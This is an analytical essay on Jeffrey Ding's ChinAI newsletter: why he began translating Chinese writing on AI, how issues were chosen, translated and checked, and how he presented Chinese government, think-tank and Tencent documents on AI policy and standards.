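# The ChinAI Newsletter, 2018–2022: how it chose, translated and presented Chinese writing on AI

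## Why Jeffrey Ding began translating Chinese writing on AI

ChinAI is an email newsletter that publishes English translations of Chinese-language writing on artificial intelligence. Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar of international relations, founded it in early 2018 and still writes it; its archive had reached issue 361 by June 2026. When he founded it, he was a graduate student at Oxford and, as he told readers in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, the China lead of the Governance of AI Program at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which researched large-scale risks. He then moved to Stanford, where he was still a postdoctoral fellow in spring 2022, and later that year became an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University.

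### From emails to a newsletter

Ding was three when his family moved from Shanghai to Iowa City, where his parents had come for graduate school. He kept up his Chinese at a weekend school and later majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa. Knowing the language led him into AI research more or less by accident. He recalled in early 2021, in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, that a new Oxford centre on AI governance was advertising for interns and listed "Chinese language expertise preferred" as the last qualification. He applied, and the centre had him work on a report about AI in China.

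During his research, Ding kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had read. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. Ding translated chapters and emailed them to about ten friends. His friends liked the translations, and the emails became weekly and then turned into a newsletter.

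The report itself, Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), came out in March of that year. Ding built it around four beliefs that he thought mistaken:

- that Chinese AI planning began with the national plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017;
- that the central government ran the whole effort from the top;
- that China was winning an AI arms race;
- that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics or safety.

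Translation helped most with the last of these. A few good counterexamples are enough to refute a claim that a discussion does not exist, and Ding had one in the book he was translating. He soon had another in a long essay on superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which he presented in issue 14 of the newsletter in 2018. No single text could refute the belief that China was winning, so Ding challenged it with an index of national capabilities, whose problems are discussed below.

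The readership grew steadily. ChinAI had more than 4,000 subscribers in June 2019, according to a witness biography published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Ding gave a figure of about 8,500 readers in early 2021, and ChinAI announced its 10,000th subscriber in spring 2022. By February 2023 the count was above 12,000, according to the commission's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023), which lists policymakers, scholars and journalists among the readers. That is a large readership for a specialist translation service, though a small one for a newsletter. Ding was ambivalent about its size. In the issue celebrating the 10,000th subscriber, he wrote that newsletters with one dominant voice can do harm if they get too big.

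### The language asymmetry

After a year of weekly issues, Ding drew up five lessons. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* summarised them in April 2019, when he had published 48 issues. Two of the five explain why the newsletter existed.

One reason was what Ding calls a language asymmetry, in which Chinese readers follow English-language work on AI far more closely than English speakers follow Chinese work. In a version of his list of reasons for TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, Ding wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big English-language developments "within a day or two". His examples were research breakthroughs at DeepMind and OpenAI, a report on malicious uses of AI, and an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed the speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology media. Many Chinese researchers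 read English and do not need the translations.

Andrew Ng, the former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had made the same observation years before Ding, according to TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76* (2019). Ding did not measure it. The evidence is testimony, but it is consistent, and some of it comes from people with no newsletter to promote. Michael Chui, who interviewed Ding for the McKinsey Global Institute, said that the institute's English reports appeared on the Chinese social network Weibo well before the institute could finish its official translations.

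The better evidence may be that English readers had missed essays that were neither secret nor obscure. Zhou Zhihua, who leads an AI laboratory at Nanjing University, had argued that researchers should not touch "strong AI" at all. His essay appeared in a China Computer Federation publication that many of the country's leading computer scientists read. Ding said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that nobody had really looked at the essay until he and others went searching for it. He had never heard of Zhao Tingyang until a friend sent him Zhao's essay on superintelligence; a professor of political philosophy then told him that Zhao was very influential in China.

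The gap could also distort how each country saw the other. Many Western observers took the State Council's 2017 plan as a sign that China had pulled ahead in national AI strategy and that their own governments had to catch up. The Chinese strategists Ding had been reading thought China was behind. Ding told Robert Wiblin in an interview that these writers pointed to three papers on AI from the Obama White House in 2016 and to Japan's plans for robotics (Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*).

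In the same conversation Ding estimated that about 60 percent of his own reading on Chinese AI was in Mandarin, though he thought some of the best work was still in English. He favored Chinese sources mostly because there were more of them. He compared the situation to that of a German who wants to understand Silicon Valley, who would not rely on *Der Spiegel*, however good its few correspondents there are, because American outlets publish so much more about the place.

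"Once that asymmetry is gone, there's no use for me," Ding told McKinsey Global Institute. By early 2021, he saw it narrowing a little. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and the DigiChina project at the think tank New America were both translating Chinese documents in bulk. Far more was still being translated from English into Chinese than the other way.

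### The claim that outsiders overrate Chinese AI

Ding's other founding claim, made in the TechNode article, was that "Western observers consistently overinflate Chinese AI capabilities." He attributed this to sensational media coverage, deliberate exaggeration by interest groups, and ignorance of what Chinese companies were doing at the technical level.

There was a great deal of excited coverage. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reported in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review essay of November 2018, that a Google search for "AI arms race" had returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and now returned more than 50,000. These figures show that the metaphor spread, but not that the people using it misjudged China's abilities, since a writer can think a race is on while believing that America leads it.

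Ding reasoned that interest groups have an incentive to say their country is falling behind, because an agency that says so has a better case for funding. His most specific example, which he gave to the Future of Life Institute, was a leaked US National Security Council memo on centralising American telecommunications for 5G. The memo cited China's lead in AI as one justification without properly connecting the two subjects.

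A translator can do more about technical ignorance than about the other two causes. Ding relied mainly on Chinese articles, one of them based on interviews with Tencent insiders, that described weaker engineering at the country's technology giants than the headlines implied. A well-chosen translation can correct an honest reader who lacks the details, but it is much less likely to sway a lobbyist or headline writer who gains from the exaggeration. So even if Ding was right about all three causes, the newsletter could address only part of the problem.

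By early 2021, Ding thought coverage had improved. He praised newer outlets whose reporters read Chinese, and he cited the Georgetown center's finding that a shrinking share of articles about AI framed it as a competition.

### The founding bet

ChinAI's standing description, which also introduces the audio edition of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter*, says that journalists and China specialists have important things to offer. But the newsletter's bet is that on many questions about AI in China, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", and they are already sharing what they know in Chinese. The newsletter would find their writing in government documents, think-tank reports, traditional media and "self-media", the Chinese term for independent writers and small outlets that publish on online platforms.

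The wager makes two claims that need different evidence. One is that a large body of informed Chinese writing is openly available but most English-speaking analysts cannot read it. Essays like Zhou's and Zhao's support this claim, as does nearly everything else Ding offered as evidence of the language asymmetry.

The other is that these writers reliably report what they know. This does not follow from the first. An engineer at a Chinese company may understand its systems better than any foreign reporter and still have reasons to overstate how good they are. A ministry may know where a programme is failing and publish only its targets. Ding's point about interest groups applies here too, since Chinese agencies and companies also compete for money and attention.

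Ding told Wiblin and Harris that Chinese writers were not discussing the ethics of using facial recognition disproportionately against ethnic minorities, because the subject was off limits. Chinese discussion of privacy, he said, mostly concerned companies and leaked bank records. He also credited foreign correspondents at the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* with reporting stories that could not appear in some of China's censored media. Because of this censorship, even someone who read everything published in Chinese could miss much of what was happening on such subjects.

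Ding's bet is therefore strongest where Chinese authors are free to disagree and have something to lose by being wrong, as when an investor assesses a company's engineering, and weakest on state surveillance. His phrase "for many of these issues" allows for exceptions but doesn't specify them.

### Kai-Fu Lee and the problem of measurement

The best-known book on the subject at the time, Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018), took the opposite view. Lee argued that the great discoveries behind the current wave of AI had mostly been made and that the contest had shifted to turning them into products. He wrote that China had several advantages in this contest: abundant data, relentless entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a government eager to help. Lee was well placed to judge because he had founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, had run Google's business in China and was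 investing in Chinese start-ups.

American policy writers took the book seriously. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* called it an insightful summary of China's engagement with AI. In a review summarised in ITIF's *AI Superpowers* (2018), Rob Atkinson thought poorly of Lee's economics but found the half on American and Chinese companies "extremely accessible and informative". *Syllabus* (2020), a reading list by Ding, Fischer and colleagues, also recommends the book for its insider's perspective on China's start-ups.

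Lee complicates ChinAI's founding bet on insiders writing in Chinese. He wrote the book in English, but he knew the companies from within and thought they were formidable. He also had money in the sector. Ding's Tencent insiders knew their company from within too, and they were unimpressed. Appeals to inside knowledge could not settle the disagreement, because it also depended on what "strong in AI" meant.

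Ding first attempted to compare China and the United States with the AI Potential Index in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. He took four drivers of AI development (hardware, data, research and talent, and the commercial sector), found proxy measures for each, and estimated each country's share of the world total. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only on data, and Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries' scores to be equal. He called the index a first cut and told readers to trust the relative sizes of the scores more than the numbers themselves.

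Ding later sharply criticized the index himself. He told Wiblin and Harris that colleagues at Oxford had debated whether he should publish it at all, and that his proxy for data had been a rough count of mobile phone users. Having the most phones does not help a country develop self-driving cars. This criticism weakens Lee's argument that abundant data gives China an advantage, and it equally weakens Ding's own assessment of data, the only driver on which he had put China ahead.

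In June 2019, in written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding tried again to address what his syllabus calls the "AI abstraction problem", in which people compare "national AI capabilities" without saying which capabilities they mean. He told the Future of Life Institute about an article that called China the world leader in generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing synthetic images and other data. He asked whether that meant China led in training the researchers, publishing the papers, or putting the technique to military use.

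In his testimony, Ding broke the question down in three ways. He compared scientific inputs and outputs, such as research spending and publications. He separated the layers of the industry, from foundations such as open-source software up to finished applications. He also compared individual subfields, with mixed results. Applicants in China filed about 900 facial-recognition patents in 2017, against fewer than 150 in the United States. From 2003 to 2015, the United States led by more than seven to one in military patents that mention "autonomous" or "unmanned" in their abstracts. He thought the American companies Waymo and Cruise were far ahead of everyone in self-driving cars.

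Ding concluded overall that China was not poised to overtake the United States, which kept structural advantages in research quality, the foundational layers and key subfields. Patent counts are a weak guide to quality, as Ding partly conceded when he linked the facial-recognition figure to demand for surveillance. His conclusion also combines the parts that his method had separated, so it depends on how much weight each part gets.

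Ding's and Lee's views were closer than they first appear. Ding ranked China second only to the United States. Lee's case rested mainly on applications, while much of the American lead that Ding described was in the foundations, so both could be right. They disagreed about how much a lead in one layer was worth. Ding did not think that skill at recognising faces would do much for a country's economy. He expected the large gains to come from AI spreading through manufacturing, transport and logistics.

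Ding tried to say exactly what he meant in the newsletter, as in the testimony. He told Wiblin and Harris that he tried to use the term "AI" as little as possible. He tried to be as careful with "China", naming the particular company, local government or think tank so that readers would not take one author's words as the view of a country of more than a billion people.

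## How an issue was chosen, translated and laid out

A typical issue of ChinAI had one feature translation and a few recommended links. Ding chose the text mostly by taste. He told McKinsey Global Institute that he would pick a piece he had enjoyed reading that week, translate it and digest it for his readers.

### Choosing the text

Ding also found texts through tips, including one from a friend in 2018 that led him to Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence. He gave the essay all of issue 14, *The Bostrom of China?*, and explained there that he did this for texts he thought particularly important. The title compared Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on superintelligence.

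Zhao has four near-term worries about AI: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons. In the long term, he considers superintelligence a threat to human existence. He wants energy to be abundant enough that people and machines need not compete for it, and he wants a kind of self-destruction bomb inside any AI system that tries to modify its own programming. He also calls for a new politics based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", his idea of a political order for the whole world.

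Asking a professor of political philosophy about Zhao's standing was a sensible but limited check. Her answer showed that educated Chinese readers took Zhao seriously, but not that he knew much about AI. Readers also could not tell from his essay what Chinese laboratories were building.

Ding also found articles through other newsletters. In August 2019, the American Mandarin Society's newsletter led him to a newspaper commentary on social credit blacklists, official lists of people the authorities consider untrustworthy. Some choices reflected his academic interests. In early 2021, he featured a Chinese scholar's essay that borrowed a theory from *International Security*, a leading journal in Ding's field.

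Ding soon took a broader view of what belonged in the newsletter. In 2018 he described its contents as "writings on AI policy and strategy from Chinese thinkers", and by mid-2019 as "Chinese-language musings on AI and related topics". In *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)*, published in spring 2022, he listed his four favorite issues of the past year. They featured a collection of jokes about AI failures, a viral story about a badly specified AI wolf, an article about an online group that resists dependence on technology, and a white paper on computing power.

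Three of those four are about AI going wrong or people trying to avoid it. They are favorites, so they may not represent the year's other issues. But an editor who thinks foreigners overrate Chinese AI will naturally enjoy articles that make it look unimpressive, and readers of the English version cannot easily tell how common such articles are in Chinese.

Ding knew that editors have this kind of influence. In mid-2019, in *My Challenge to Bill Bishop and the Gatekeepers*, he criticised Bishop, who writes the widely read China newsletter Sinocism, for promoting the idea of a new Cold War. One of his complaints was that Bishop had highlighted the claim "China foresees new Cold War with U.S." based on one Peking University professor, who had spoken only of preparing for a worst case. A newsletter that translates one author a week also risks presenting one person's view as China's. Ding wanted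 more gatekeepers, and more varied ones, and he thought ChinAI was becoming one. He also tried to feature women's voices in at least half of each week's links.

### From the Chinese original to the email

Ding put the full English text in a shared Google Doc, where readers could comment, and linked to it from the issue. In 2018 he thanked readers for their comments and wrote that he hoped to build a community of people interested in the subject.

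The email contained a much shorter version, which for Zhao's essay was a summary of a few paragraphs. By early 2021 the emails could include long quotations, as in ChinAI's *Weaponized Interdependence in Chinese cyberstrategy discussions*. That issue opens with the English abstract of a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argued that countries that control the hubs of global networks can spy on others (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off (the "chokepoint effect").

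A paragraph headed "Context" then introduces the Chinese text, an essay in the journal *China Information Security* by Xu Xiujun, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In the first of two long quotations, Xu applies the American theory to the internet and to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. In the second, he recommends that China build up its own network hubs so that it can deter the United States and retaliate if necessary.

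Ding left some of Xu's Chinese terms in brackets after the English, so readers who know Chinese can check the translation. Xu's "oversight powers" (监视权) and "blocking powers" (阻断权) correspond to the panopticon and the chokepoint. Even without Chinese, a reader can compare Xu's argument with the abstract above it.

By March 2024, Ding was putting a standard note at the top of the Google Doc. Above Anne (2024), *In the AI era, is translation already dead?*, he describes the translations as "informal and unofficial" and gives all credit for the original work to its authors. He allows others to share excerpts if they cite his translation, and he warns commenters that anyone with the link can see the document. He used the same wording above Synced's *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), followed by the editors' names, the outlet, the date and a link to the Chinese original.

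### An issue with three voices

ChinAI published issue 73, *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, in November 2019. Beijing's science commission and a district government had set up the academy, a research body, a year earlier. It had just held its first global conference, with 1,500 people attending. One of them wrote about the conference for ChinAI and asked to remain anonymous.

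The issue begins by listing the academy's backers, among them the Ministry of Science and Technology, leading universities, and companies such as Baidu and the image-recognition specialist Megvii. It also names the people whose speeches and slides the contributor excerpted, including a vice minister, the dean of the academy's research institute, and Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.

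The contributor's takeaways come next, under their own heading. The contributor was impressed by the "immense efforts" of local governments to carry out the national AI plan. The academy aimed to support 300 scholars with about $71,000 a year, and its dean complained that even the youngest was too old, since Turing and Gödel had made their breakthroughs at 24. The contributor had doubts about Peng Cheng, which was building a code-sharing site partly in case the United States cut off access to GitHub, the American site that programmers worldwide use. Researchers want to be on the same platform as their collaborators, so a latecomer would struggle.

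Ding's comments, which follow separately as "Jeff's thoughts", are much harsher about the academy. The dean had claimed that his institute released the world's largest dataset for object detection, the task of finding and identifying things in pictures. Ding checked the research paper and found that the work was Megvii's, with the academy listed in the acknowledgements alongside two established state funding schemes. His self-described "cynical take" was that the academy mainly let bureaucrats believe they were doing cool AI things, although he exempted its work on ethics and safety.

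Ding had a higher opinion of Peng Cheng Laboratory, because its CloudBrain system would give universities and smaller companies computing power to train models. The laboratory had 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) and planned to reach 1,000 the next year. But he cautioned that such totals are often misleading. CloudBrain seemed to consist of machines in different cities, which cannot work together as fast as a single supercomputer.

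The headings separate the dean's boast, the contributor's cautious enthusiasm and Ding's doubts. A single blended article would have hidden the disagreement between Ding and the contributor about how much the academy mattered. Ding credited the paper to Megvii because its supervising author was the company's chief scientist, but he admitted that it was unclear from the acknowledgements what the academy had paid for or organised.

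The arrangement works less well for the contributor, because readers cannot allow for any interest an anonymous witness may have in the outcome. They also have no Chinese original to compare with the witness's own notes from a conference. The linked Google Doc did include extracts from the speeches and translated slides as well as the notes.

### Four to Forward

The issue closes with "Four to Forward", a list of four recommended links. The must-read is a history of Chinese AI from the 1950s to the 1980s by Jieshu Wang, a doctoral student at Arizona State University. She describes how Qian Xuesen, the father of China's space programme, came to associate AI with telepathy and other supposed human powers.

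Ding labelled the other three links should-reads:

- an essay by Yuan Yang of the *Financial Times* on how journalists had helped to create a "Scary China" narrative;
- AI ethics principles from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon;
- a comparison of AI research in the United States, China and Europe by Stefan Torges.

He disclosed that he had given an interview for the board's study, and he noted that Torges had used his congressional testimony.

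The section was plainer in 2018. Issue 14 also had four items, under the heading "This Week's ChinAI Links", but one announced Ding's own talk in London and another concerned a planned technology summit. The heading was still "ChinAI Links" in issue 54, on Bishop, which links to the *DigiChina Digest* that Tai and Webster (2019) published on June 20 for the DigiChina translation project. "Four to Forward" had joined the heading by August 2019, when Ding sent out issue 61, *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?*, but that issue did not have the labels. The name therefore dates from that summer, and the regular labels began sometime between August and November.

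Ding still used the label "should-read" in November 2022. CSET, the Georgetown research center where he had been a research fellow in 2019, reported in *A Critique of Health Codes as the Digital Leviathan* (2022) that he had given that label to its study of China's AI workforce.

Ding often used the links to dispute English-language accounts. In the early 2021 issue on Xu's essay, he recommended the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body. The commission warned that without action, the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade. Ding dismissed this as "obligatory marketing" for a Washington audience but liked some of the report's more moderate proposals.

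In the same section, Ding discussed a widely reported finding from Stanford's AI Index that China had overtaken the United States in citations of AI journal articles. He replied that authors can accumulate citations by publishing a lot of derivative work. In the same index, China was far behind on conference papers and on field-adjusted citation impact.

This was a good, direct correction of an exaggerated claim, but it was based on English-language data. Xu's essay, which Ding translated for the issue, offered no evidence about the quality of Chinese research. On this question, ChinAI was useful more because of Ding's knowledge of the subject than because of his access to Chinese texts.

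### Contributors and subscriptions

Ding told ChinAI readers in 2019 that severe neck pain the previous year had made him realise he couldn't "churn out 10,000 word translations every week anymore". By mid-2019 he was calling the translations "(sometimes) weekly". A long text could run over more than one issue. Issue 49 had the first half of an 18-page investigation of face-scan payments, and issue 54 had the rest.

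Other people took on more of the work. Ryan Soh, a stock market analyst who had studied Chinese at Tsinghua University, worked with Ding on the social credit issue. Zixian Ma helped with the technical passages in the story of the AI wolf.

Contributors were volunteers until mid-2019, when Ding proposed voluntary subscriptions at $16 a month. He admitted he had done no market research on the price, and he thought of the payments as tips. Every issue would remain free, because he wanted everyone to be able to join the debate and because tipping writers online was common in China. He planned to give a tenth of the proceeds to GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their impact.

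ChinAI had more than 100 paying subscribers by November 2019, and Ding said a good chunk of the money went to contributors. If the proposed price held, 100 subscribers brought in about $1,600 a month before costs and donations, which would pay for some translation but hardly for a professional staff. The only extra Ding offered subscribers was a library document that sorted the translations by category.

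### Around the Horn

In some weeks Ding replaced the feature translation with "Around the Horn", a set of short previews of ten Chinese articles. Readers then voted on which one he should translate next. The series had reached its 13th edition by November 27, 2023 (Ding, 2023). Later editions came roughly seven to ten issues apart. If the earlier ones were spaced similarly, the first appeared in 2021 or early 2022.

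ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, from 2025, shows the later rules. All ten articles had appeared within the previous week or so. Ding linked each title to the Chinese original and added a few sentences of summary and a note on the source. For a report on data labelling, he explained that CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Other candidates covered a bug in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a field test of facial recognition at tourist sites, and an ice factory during a heatwave. Readers voted by email or in the comments, and paying subscribers' votes counted "a little more".

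One reader asked in the comments for number nine, an analysis by the technology outlet Synced of the State Council's new plan for spreading AI through the economy, and Ding translated it. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the vote because many ballots would have gone to Ding's inbox and he did not say how much extra weight subscribers' votes received.

The vote gave readers only a small say, because Ding had already picked the ten candidates. The previews may matter more, because they show readers the texts that weren't chosen, with links, whereas an ordinary issue presents only one text. Ding was still using the format in 2026, when ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* had the same ten previews and reader vote.

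### Who checked the translations

ChinAI had no formal review. The best substitute was a check by any specialist who was willing. The social credit issue featured a commentary on a teacher in Shandong whom the authorities had blacklisted for beating pupils with textbooks. Ding asked Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, and Shazeda Ahmed, a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, to look at the translations.

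Daum led him to a second article that explained in more detail how the blacklists worked. Ahmed clarified terms of art and gave Ding's analysis what he called a "sanity check". Their help was valuable because the Chinese term for "credit system" (信用体系) is ambiguous. It can mean the national or provincial social credit systems, but people also confuse these with the central bank's credit records and the courts' blacklists, and a fluent translator who did not know the law could easily have done the same.

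Ding wanted someone to do this editing for every issue. He credited no reviewer in the issues on the Beijing academy and Xu's essay, so the practice was at best irregular.

Specialists could also do little about what a single text leaves out. Ding had written that many readers would be surprised to see such open criticism of social credit. He later added notes on a 2019 survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, in which 80 percent of 2,209 Chinese respondents approved of social credit systems and 1 percent disapproved. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a state programme to a researcher, but the result is still a good reason not to infer public opinion from a newspaper commentary.

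Readers caught some mistakes. In issue 54, Ding corrected a passage from the previous week that had equated nuclear war with human extinction, after many readers pointed out the difference. Any subscriber could spot that error because it was in his English commentary. Mistranslations are harder to catch. The links to the originals are most useful to people who read Chinese, who need ChinAI least, and other readers depend on one of them to point out errors in the Google Doc.

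The translations contain some small slips. The 2025 translation of the Synced article, for example, refers to "my China's economic development", probably a half-corrected translation of the Chinese for "our country". This wouldn't mislead readers, and the label "informal" fairly covers it.

A smooth sentence with the wrong meaning is more dangerous. Anne, a professional translator, gave an example in the *FT Chinese* op-ed that Ding translated in March 2024. An English abstract said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children develop speech more slowly. Someone arguing online took this to mean that there was some evidence, if not much. Anne explained that in academic English the phrase means the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Google Translate and ChatGPT both made the same mistake.

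Anne valued ChatGPT for suggesting idiomatic Chinese phrases, for which she would once have phoned her sister, a linguist. She did not think it translated better than Google Translate, and it could not give her a word that meant "imitation" and also rhymed. She was translating into Chinese, the opposite direction from ChinAI, and using the systems of early 2024. Today's models are much better.

She compared machine translation to McDonald's and the best human translators to chefs in three-star restaurants, who would survive by serving the most demanding customers. In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, Ding preferred to think of his own work as the soup noodles from a "hole-in-the-wall shop which all the locals swear by".

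## Government, think-tank and company documents

*Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative* (2017), the book that led Ding to start the newsletter, was produced jointly by CAICT, a ministry's think tank, and Tencent, a private company. Its four editors were CAICT's Internet Law Research Center, Tencent Research Institute, Tencent's AI laboratory and Tencent's platform for outside software developers.

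CAICT answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its law center advises government departments on legislation and brings officials and companies together, according to the editors' profile in the official English edition of Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Tencent Research Institute studies public policy for Tencent, and its dean, Jason Si, is a vice president of the company. Neither CAICT nor the institute is likely to publish much that would embarrass the ministry or Tencent, respectively.

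The book covers the history of AI, the state of the industry, competition between countries, and the effects on individuals, businesses and society. Ding translated some of its chapters and sections. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he cited the chapters calling for more awareness of AI safety. Those chapters show that a ministry's think tank and Tencent were willing to publish on the subject under their own names in 2017, but not whether anyone at Tencent built its products differently as a result.

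Palgrave Macmillan published the 32-chapter, 322-page English edition in October 2020, when ChinAI was more than two years old. The publisher promotes it as an explanation of how the Chinese government plans to use AI. But three of the four editors are parts of Tencent, so the book is probably equally useful as a record of what a large company hoped the government would support.

### What a white paper is for

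Most of the official documents that Ding translated later were white papers, long reports that survey a field and often recommend policy. Companies and officials read Chinese white papers, which are not law, for signs of what the government will encourage or regulate next. A paper from CAICT carries extra weight because the think tank often represents its ministry's position, as Matt Sheehan pointed out in MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021).

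A company's white paper is also aimed at customers and regulators. Tencent launched one at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on July 10, 2020, together with four commercial AI platforms, two of them for entertainment and broadcasting (Tencent, 2020). The company's press release translated the title as "Ambient Intelligence", while its research institute used "Massive Intelligence" when introducing a speech by Si (2020).

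Ding and Caroline Meinhardt translated Tencent's white paper, and *MIT Technology Review* reported on their translation within three weeks. The magazine focused on a passage about deepfakes, realistic fake images and videos made with AI. Tencent called the technique "highly creative and groundbreaking" and urged regulators to "be prudent", according to *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* (Hao, 2020). *Deepfakes for Good*, a commentary on the white paper, pointed out that Tencent had a vested interest because it wanted to commercialise the technique.

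The translation is therefore strong evidence of what Tencent wanted from regulators, but it does little to show that deepfakes do more good than harm. The company's slogan, "Tech for Social Good", calls for the same caution. Tencent first announced it publicly in January 2018 at an event held by its research institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy*. Ding was careful when he discussed the slogan with KAS, a German political foundation, saying that Chinese companies were "at least professing to do more self-regulation".

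### The standards papers

Ding also translated parts of two white papers on technical standards, the agreed specifications used to make products work together or to test them. Both came from the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another think tank under the same ministry as CAICT.

CESI published the first in January 2018, with help from more than 30 companies, universities and associations. Ding chose two sections to translate, one on safety, ethics and privacy and the other on why standards matter. Paul Triolo edited Ding's translation, which DigiChina published in June as *Translation* (2018).

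In its discussion of safety, the document contrasted AI with nuclear technology. Governments can watch the expensive infrastructure that a nuclear programme needs, but anyone with the right skills can write an AI program anywhere, and nobody can easily track where it spreads. Because the usual controls would not work, the document called for developers to make sure from the start that a system's goals matched the interests and morals of most people. It also called for people to be able to find out how and why a system had reached a decision, since otherwise nobody could settle who was liable for it. It complained that engineers tended to ignore ethical questions.

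On privacy, they observed that AI can infer facts about a person's friends and relatives, who never agreed to share anything. They also warned that government departments might misuse personal data. The warning is brief and follows some praise for the better services such data would make possible. Even so, it qualifies Ding's later remark that Chinese discussion of privacy mostly concerned companies, because an official institute had raised government misuse, in general terms, in a document Ding himself had translated.

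The passage that best suited Ding's campaign against exaggeration comes in the section on standards, where CESI wrote that China still lagged behind developed countries overall, with a "relatively large" gap in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. An official admission of weakness is usually more credible than a boast, but CESI, like the American agencies that Ding distrusted, had something to gain from saying that its country was behind. It is the main Chinese body for standards in information technology, and it went on to argue that more work on standards would help.

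Ding, Triolo and Samm Sacks explained the international side in a companion article, DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018). Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had set up a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in October 2017, and it met in Beijing the following April. The article gave several reasons why the Chinese government cared:

- A company whose patents are essential to a standard collects royalties from everyone who builds to it.
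- Common specifications make it easier to pool data and connect systems.
- Testing can prevent accidents that would turn the public against the technology.
- Officials wanted a "right to speak" in international bodies, because they felt that China had been absent when others wrote the rules of the internet.

In China, a standard can work much like a regulation, because the authorities can audit companies against it even when it is not formally binding. The three analysts worried that if China succeeded abroad, government-led technical organisations would take influence from the independent civil-society groups that join the debate in North America and Europe.

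They wrote that CESI regarded standards as crucial to "seizing a new round of technology dominance". Ding's translation, published the same day, has a very similar phrase, but with "initiative" instead of "dominance", and there it describes what the United States, the European Union and Japan were trying to do. CESI may well have wanted China to compete in the same way, but someone who read only the analysis would think that CESI had announced a Chinese bid for dominance.

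China followed up on its interest in SC 42. In April 2020, according to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards, it set up a national committee to mirror the international one, with CESI as its secretariat. The committee is evidence of sustained effort, though not yet of influence. In early 2021 Xu Xiujun, whose essay on cyber strategy Ding translated for issue 134, still put China's share of ISO standards below 1 percent.

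The second standards paper, the China Electronics Standardization Institute's *Biometric Recognition White Paper* (2019), covered technology that identifies people by their faces, fingerprints, irises or voices. Ding translated the parts on the industry, government support and domestic standards. The contributors included SenseTime, CloudWalk, Xiaomi and Ant Financial, and his most useful comment was that Megvii and Yitu, two of China's "big four" facial-recognition companies, were missing. A reader without his knowledge of the industry would hardly have noticed their absence, which he did not explain.

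CESI reported that China had more than 4,000 biometrics companies and that the market had grown from 80 million yuan in 2002 to 17 billion in 2018. Fingerprint recognition accounted for over a third of the market and face recognition for 16 percent. The footnote for these figures cites a commercial research firm's forecast of investment prospects, not official statistics.

According to the white paper, the top five of 39 face-recognition algorithms in a 2018 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology were Chinese. This is stronger evidence because an American agency had no reason to favor Chinese companies, and it counts against any simple claim that outsiders overrate Chinese AI. It also fits the view Ding gave to Congress's advisory commission in June 2019 that China's strength varied greatly from one subfield to another.

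CESI also listed the industry's problems, including uneven product quality, too little testing and companies' weak awareness of standards. Its diagnosis may be correct, but fixing these problems would bring CESI more work, because it was the third-party testing agency for biometric products and ran the secretariat of the committee that wrote the standards.

### A lecture, a strategy essay and a trade fair

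In 2018, Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. ChinAI published a translation of part of the lecture. The translators then finished the text, and DigiChina edited it and published it that November in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018).

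Tan's assessment was more cautious than many headlines of the time. He told the legislators that AI had made breakthroughs on narrow tasks but that general AI was still at its starting stage. He said current systems had "IQ, but not EQ" and that there was much they could not do. He blamed several past slumps in the field on unrealistic goals and warned of speculative bubbles.

Parts of the lecture are formulaic. Tan said the developed countries were concentrating on core technologies, top talent and standards to grasp dominance in a new round of scientific competition. CESI had used nearly the same sentence in January. Such repetition is good evidence of how Chinese officials were expected to talk about AI. But it makes the documents weaker evidence of what any one author thought, and two papers containing the same stock phrase should not count as independent opinions.

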